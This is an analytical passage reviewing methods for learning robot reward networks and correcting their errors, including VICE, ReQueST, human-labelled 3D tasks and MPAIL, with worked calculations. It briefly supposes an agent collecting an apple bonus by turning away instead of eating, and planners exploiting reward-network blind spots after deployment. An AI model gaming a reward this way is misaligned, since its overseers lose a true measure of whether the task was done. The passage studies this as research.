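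Suppose a fraction $q$ of the visited states are successes, distributed like the examples. For these states, $p_\pi(s)=q\,p_E(s)$, so their score is $1/(1+q)$. The score is 0.99 when 1% of visited states are successes, 0.67 when half are, and 0.50 when all are. A failure appears in none of the examples, so it scores zero once the robot has visited it. A success therefore outranks a visited failure even after its score has halved.

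The ranking among successes is less reliable. Suppose a book can go into either of two slots on a shelf, 90% of the examples show the left slot, and the robot now uses both equally often and never fails. The left slot then scores $0.9/(0.9+0.5)=0.64$ and the right one $0.1/(0.1+0.5)=0.17$, although both are correct. If none of the examples showed the right slot, it would score zero, the same as dropping the book. This calculation is for a plain classifier. The classifier in VICE also accounts for how likely the policy was to choose each action, and in theory its reward converges to the log-probability of success.

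The harm should be greatest when there are few examples, because real successes are then more likely to look different from all of them. According to Singh and colleagues, VICE usually needed about 50,000 success images to learn a task from camera input. Their combined method needed only 80, plus the questions it asked a person. When the person confirms a success, the method adds it to the examples, which partly offsets its also being among the failures. This may be one reason the combination succeeded on all three tasks.

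### ReQueST: searching for mistakes before the robot acts

Both remedies so far work only after the robot has reached a misleading state. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) instead search for the reward network's mistakes in imagined trajectories, using a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization).

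The method begins by training a generative model of trajectories on recordings of random motion. An optimizer then uses this model to create trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward network is an ensemble of four classifiers trained on these labels. Each class has a fixed reward, for instance 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, and the predicted reward is the average of these values weighted by the ensemble's probabilities. After several rounds of queries and retraining, a gradient planner uses the finished network to control the agent.

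Each round creates one trajectory for each of four objectives. The last column describes typical results in Car Racing, a video game seen from above.

| The optimizer maximizes | Purpose | Typical query in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | Find outcomes that the network overrates | Driving down the road and turning |
| Negative predicted reward | Add unsafe outcomes to the data | Leaving the road as fast as possible |
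| Disagreement among the classifiers | Find labels likely to change the network | Driving to the edge of the road and slowing down |
| Distance from labelled trajectories | Make the data more varied | Standing still |

The first objective is the one the planner uses, so it tends to produce the plans that a planner would choose. If the network has overrated one of them, the user's label corrects the error before the agent acts. The method also seeks out disagreement, because a label is most informative where the classifiers differ, whereas PL-MPC subtracts disagreement from a plan's score.

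An unrestricted search could produce trajectories that make no sense to the user. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism. If $J$ is one of the four objectives and $p(\tau)$ is the generative model's probability for trajectory $\tau$, each query solves

$$\max_\tau\ J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau).$$

Suppose one trajectory has $J=5$ and $\log p=-20$, and another has $J=3$ and $\log p=-2$. With $\lambda=0.05$, the first has the higher score $J+\lambda\log p$, 4 to 2.9, but with $\lambda=0.2$ the second does, 2.6 to 1. The realism term has a similar purpose to the denoising penalty of Boney and colleagues, but it applies while the network is being corrected, not while the robot is planning.

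### An overrated corner and a hidden trap

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and Car Racing. Programs acted as the users and labelled the queries, so the experiments did not test the effects of human mistakes or fatigue.

In the navigation task, an agent must reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It starts in the lower left corner, near the goal, during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during the test. The first labelled data came from demonstrations in which the agent moved up and to the right to reach the goal. The network extrapolated that continuing past the goal in the same direction would also be good. The first reward-maximizing queries were therefore in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, and later queries were concentrated inside the goal region. The error was broad because the network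 had extended a trend beyond the data, so smoothing the network would probably not have removed it.

The finished network classified all unsafe states as unsafe, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with two baselines whose queries were real trajectories from the training environment. One baseline generated them with a planner that maximized the current reward, and the other with random actions. These trajectories rarely came near the trap, so the baselines' networks detected no unsafe states and their agents failed 75% of the time.

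Most of this advantage came from ReQueST's ability to query any position on the map. Each query in this task was a single jump from the starting point to the chosen position, a move the agent itself could never make. Another baseline, which queried random positions across the map, also learned the task's regions, but more slowly. When the test used the same starting point as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines that used real trajectories, and sometimes did worse.

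The experiments also do not show that searching for overrated outcomes was essential. Reddy and colleagues removed each objective in turn. In navigation, removing the disagreement queries lowered accuracy averaged over the whole map, but removing the reward-maximizing queries did not. The novelty queries also went to the corners of the map, so they probably found the overrated corner too. However, an average over the whole map can hide a few overrated states. In Car Racing, removing the reward-minimizing queries most reduced the true reward that a planner collected, because few other queries showed the car off the road.

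### How realistic the queries should be

The best setting of $\lambda$ differed between the domains. With $\lambda=0$, the optimizer can place states anywhere. Reddy and colleagues write $\lambda=\infty$ for the case where it chooses only the actions, and sometimes the starting state, and the dynamics model determines everything that follows.

| Domain | Difference between training and test | Best $\lambda$ |
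|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Digits 5 to 9 in training, 0 to 4 in the test | An intermediate value |
| 2D navigation | Starting points in opposite corners | 0 |
| Car Racing | None | $\infty$ |

The navigation result shows only that the method works as intended, because Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that $\lambda=0$ would work and $\lambda=\infty$ would not, and they tested only those two extremes. The pattern still makes sense, since queries about unfamiliar states help when the agent will later encounter such states. In Car Racing it never does, so unrealistic queries use labels on errors that don't affect its driving. Many of these queries were also incomprehensible, even with a large finite $\lambda$, until Reddy and colleagues fixed the starting image to a real one and limited how far later images could depart from the model's predictions.

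A robot's planner can reach only the views its actions can produce, so correcting the network's scores for freely chosen images could miss a view of the gripper that the network overrates. Having the optimizer choose only actions, as with $\lambda=\infty$, avoids this problem. But if the queries always begin in the laboratory and the robot later works in a kitchen, the search will never find the network's errors on kitchen images. One option is to take starting images from many places and still let the optimizer choose only the actions.

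### Human labellers in a 3D environment

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with people instead of simulated users. An agent with a first-person camera had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the task it could fall off the edge of the arena, and in another it had to avoid touching certain blocks.

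Contractors first spent 160 hours exploring the environment while trying to stay safe, and these recordings trained the dynamics model. One contractor then watched short predicted videos and drew a curve of the reward over time for each, between −1 and 1. The curve was meant to rise as the agent approached the nearest visible apple and to be negative near danger. The contractor first labeled 500 videos of random actions, which took eight hours. The next 200 videos took two hours and had been optimized by gradient ascent, half for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest. The optimizer changed only the actions, using gradients that passed through both the reward network and the dynamics model.

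In the arena with an edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than the training of an agent that learned by trial and error from the true reward. Contractors caused nearly all of the remaining falls by mistake while exploring. These results show that people can judge predicted videos well enough to train a useful reward network, but not how much the optimized queries contributed, because the trial-and-error agent also differed in every other respect.

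The planner used at deployment was also weak. It generated 128 random action sequences, chose the one with the highest predicted return, carried out its first 50 steps and planned again. If errors are independent and normal, the highest-scoring of 128 equally good plans is overrated by about $2.6\sigma$. The search for queries could follow derivatives and was probably much stronger, so the reward network faced a harder search in training than in use, which is safer than the reverse.

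The agent may have been able to earn a hand-written bonus for eating apples without eating one. A reward for being near an apple would make the agent walk up to it and stay there, so Rahtz and colleagues added 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. Such a drop normally means that the agent has eaten the apple, but turning away quickly might also produce it, because the apple would no longer be visible. The agent's success at eating apples suggests that this was not its main strategy, though a stronger planner might find it.

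The labels also cannot correct the dynamics model. If the model predicts that the agent stops just before the edge, a person will rightly label the video safe. If the agent then falls, the reward network is not the source of the error, so more labels for such videos will not help.

### A reward trained against its own MPPI planner

ReQueST trains the reward network with one search and uses it with another. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, use MPPI for both. Their method, MPAIL, learns from recordings of a demonstrator's states, without the actions. MPPI plans with the current reward network and controls the robot. A classifier $D$ then learns to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from the robot's, where a transition is a pair of successive states. The cycle repeats with the new reward

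$$r(s,s')=\log D(s,s')-\log\big(1-D(s,s')\big).$$

As in VICE, everything the robot does counts as a negative example, so a transition that MPPI wrongly selects loses its high score when the robot repeats it. A second network estimates the reward beyond the planner's ten-step horizon. MPPI samples 512 action sequences in each of five iterations. Its temperature falls during training, so its search becomes greedier while the reward is still changing.

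With the best possible classifier, this reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the demonstrator makes a transition to how often the robot does. Han and colleagues use this to show that training stops changing the planner's behaviour once it matches the demonstrator's. At that point the ideal reward is zero for every transition either of them makes, so the network no longer ranks these transitions, and its scores for all others depend on extrapolation. The planner may do well with such a reward because it starts each search from its previous plan and stays near familiar behaviour, but a different planner might not.

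Han and colleagues compared MPAIL with GAIL, a method that trains a policy network against a similar classifier, in a simulated navigation task. A car had to learn from four demonstrations to drive to a point about 14 metres away. MPAIL learned the task with less than half as much practice as GAIL. The researchers then placed the cars at random positions and angles in a square 40 metres wide, most of it far from the demonstrations. MPAIL's planner reached the goal from many more of these positions than GAIL's policy. In this task, searching against the learned reward therefore helped in unfamiliar places, where one would expect the network's errors to be largest.

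The more relevant comparison used a small real car. Each method learned in simulation from a single recorded lap, then drove the car without further training. One method, IRL-MPC, gave an MPPI planner the reward that GAIL had trained against a policy. The table shows the distance from the demonstrated path and the speed over each method's best five laps. The demonstrator drove at 1.0 metres per second.

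| Method | Optimizer in training | Controller on the real car | Average distance | Largest distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Policy (PPO) | Policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| IRL-MPC | Policy (PPO) | MPPI | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL | MPPI | MPPI | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

Han and colleagues conclude that including the planner in training produces a better reward. The difference between the last two rows fits this conclusion, but other differences between the methods could also explain it. IRL-MPC worked best without the network that estimates later reward, while MPAIL used one. The reward formulas also differ, since GAIL uses $\log D$ alone. Both formulas rank single transitions in the same order but can rank whole plans differently. For example, if one plan has two transitions with MPAIL rewards of 3 and −3, and another has two with rewards of 0,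 both plans total 0 under MPAIL's formula. Under $\log D$, the first totals −3.10 and the second −1.39, so a planner maximizing $\log D$ would choose the second. A fair test would keep the same formula and set of networks and change only the optimizer used in training.

In the first two rows, IRL-MPC optimized a reward trained without a planner, yet its average distance was smaller than that of the policy trained with the same reward. The planner would probably have done worse if the reward network had many errors that MPPI could easily find.

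Han and colleagues also report that spectral normalization of the classifier appeared to make training more stable and improve performance, though they say they did not study such details rigorously. This is one of the few observations of MPPI with a smoothed reward network, but the reward kept changing as the planner searched, so it does not show whether smoothing would protect a network that is no longer being trained.

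### Errors that remain after retraining

Human labels take effort to collect, but these experiments needed only a few dozen answers for each of the robot arm's tasks and ten hours of drawing for the apples. A robot with a hundred tasks would need a hundred times as much labeling unless one network could share what it learned between them. VICE and MPAIL don't need people to keep supplying labels, but their rule cannot recognize a success that differs from the examples. This matters little for following a recorded lap and more for a task that a robot can complete in many ways.

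People must also be able to judge what they see. If the gripper hides the gap between drawer and cabinet, a person looking at the same image as the network cannot tell whether the drawer is closed. A wrong "yes" would reinforce the error the question was meant to remove. After the robot has acted, a second camera or a look at the real drawer would solve this, but a predicted image has a second view only if the dynamics model can generate one. Reddy and colleagues add that for long and complex tasks, such as running a public transit system, people may be unable to evaluate the behaviour at all.

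Correcting one error can create another, because a network's scores for different images depend on the same weights. If a person labels images of drawers with a hidden gap as failures, the network may start to score closed drawers too low when the gripper is in front of them. The corrected network therefore needs a new search. MPAIL repeats the search throughout training, but Han and colleagues note that adversarial imitation methods tend to oscillate strongly, and they had to balance how often they updated each network.

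The number of searches also matters, even with an unchanged planner. Suppose one plan in 100 million falls in a blind spot of the reward network and outscores every plan outside it, and each search samples 9,000 plans independently. Two hundred searches during training sample 1.8 million plans and have about a 2% chance of finding the blind spot. A deployed robot that plans 100 times per episode samples 90 million plans in 100 episodes, which gives it about a 59% chance. Retraining removes common errors first, so rare ones remain at deployment. People who keep labeling the robot's highest-scoring outcomes after deployment can correct such an error, but only after the robot has acted on it.

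A stronger planner could reach the reward network's remaining errors sooner. MPAIL, like conservative objective models, uses the same search in training and afterwards, but its search, MPPI, is weak when there are many action coordinates. On a simulated four-legged robot with 80 coordinates per plan, MPAIL learned to walk more slowly than a policy did. Its reward network was trained only against what this limited search could find, so replacing MPPI with a planner that follows derivatives would expose the network to a kind of search that was absent from training.

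Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report freezing the retrained reward network and then increasing the planner's search budget. This test would be straightforward in a simulator. The experimenter would plan against the network before and after retraining, using several search budgets and at least one planner not used in the training, and record the true reward each time. If retraining only removed the errors that one planner could find, the true reward would hold up for that planner and fall for the others.
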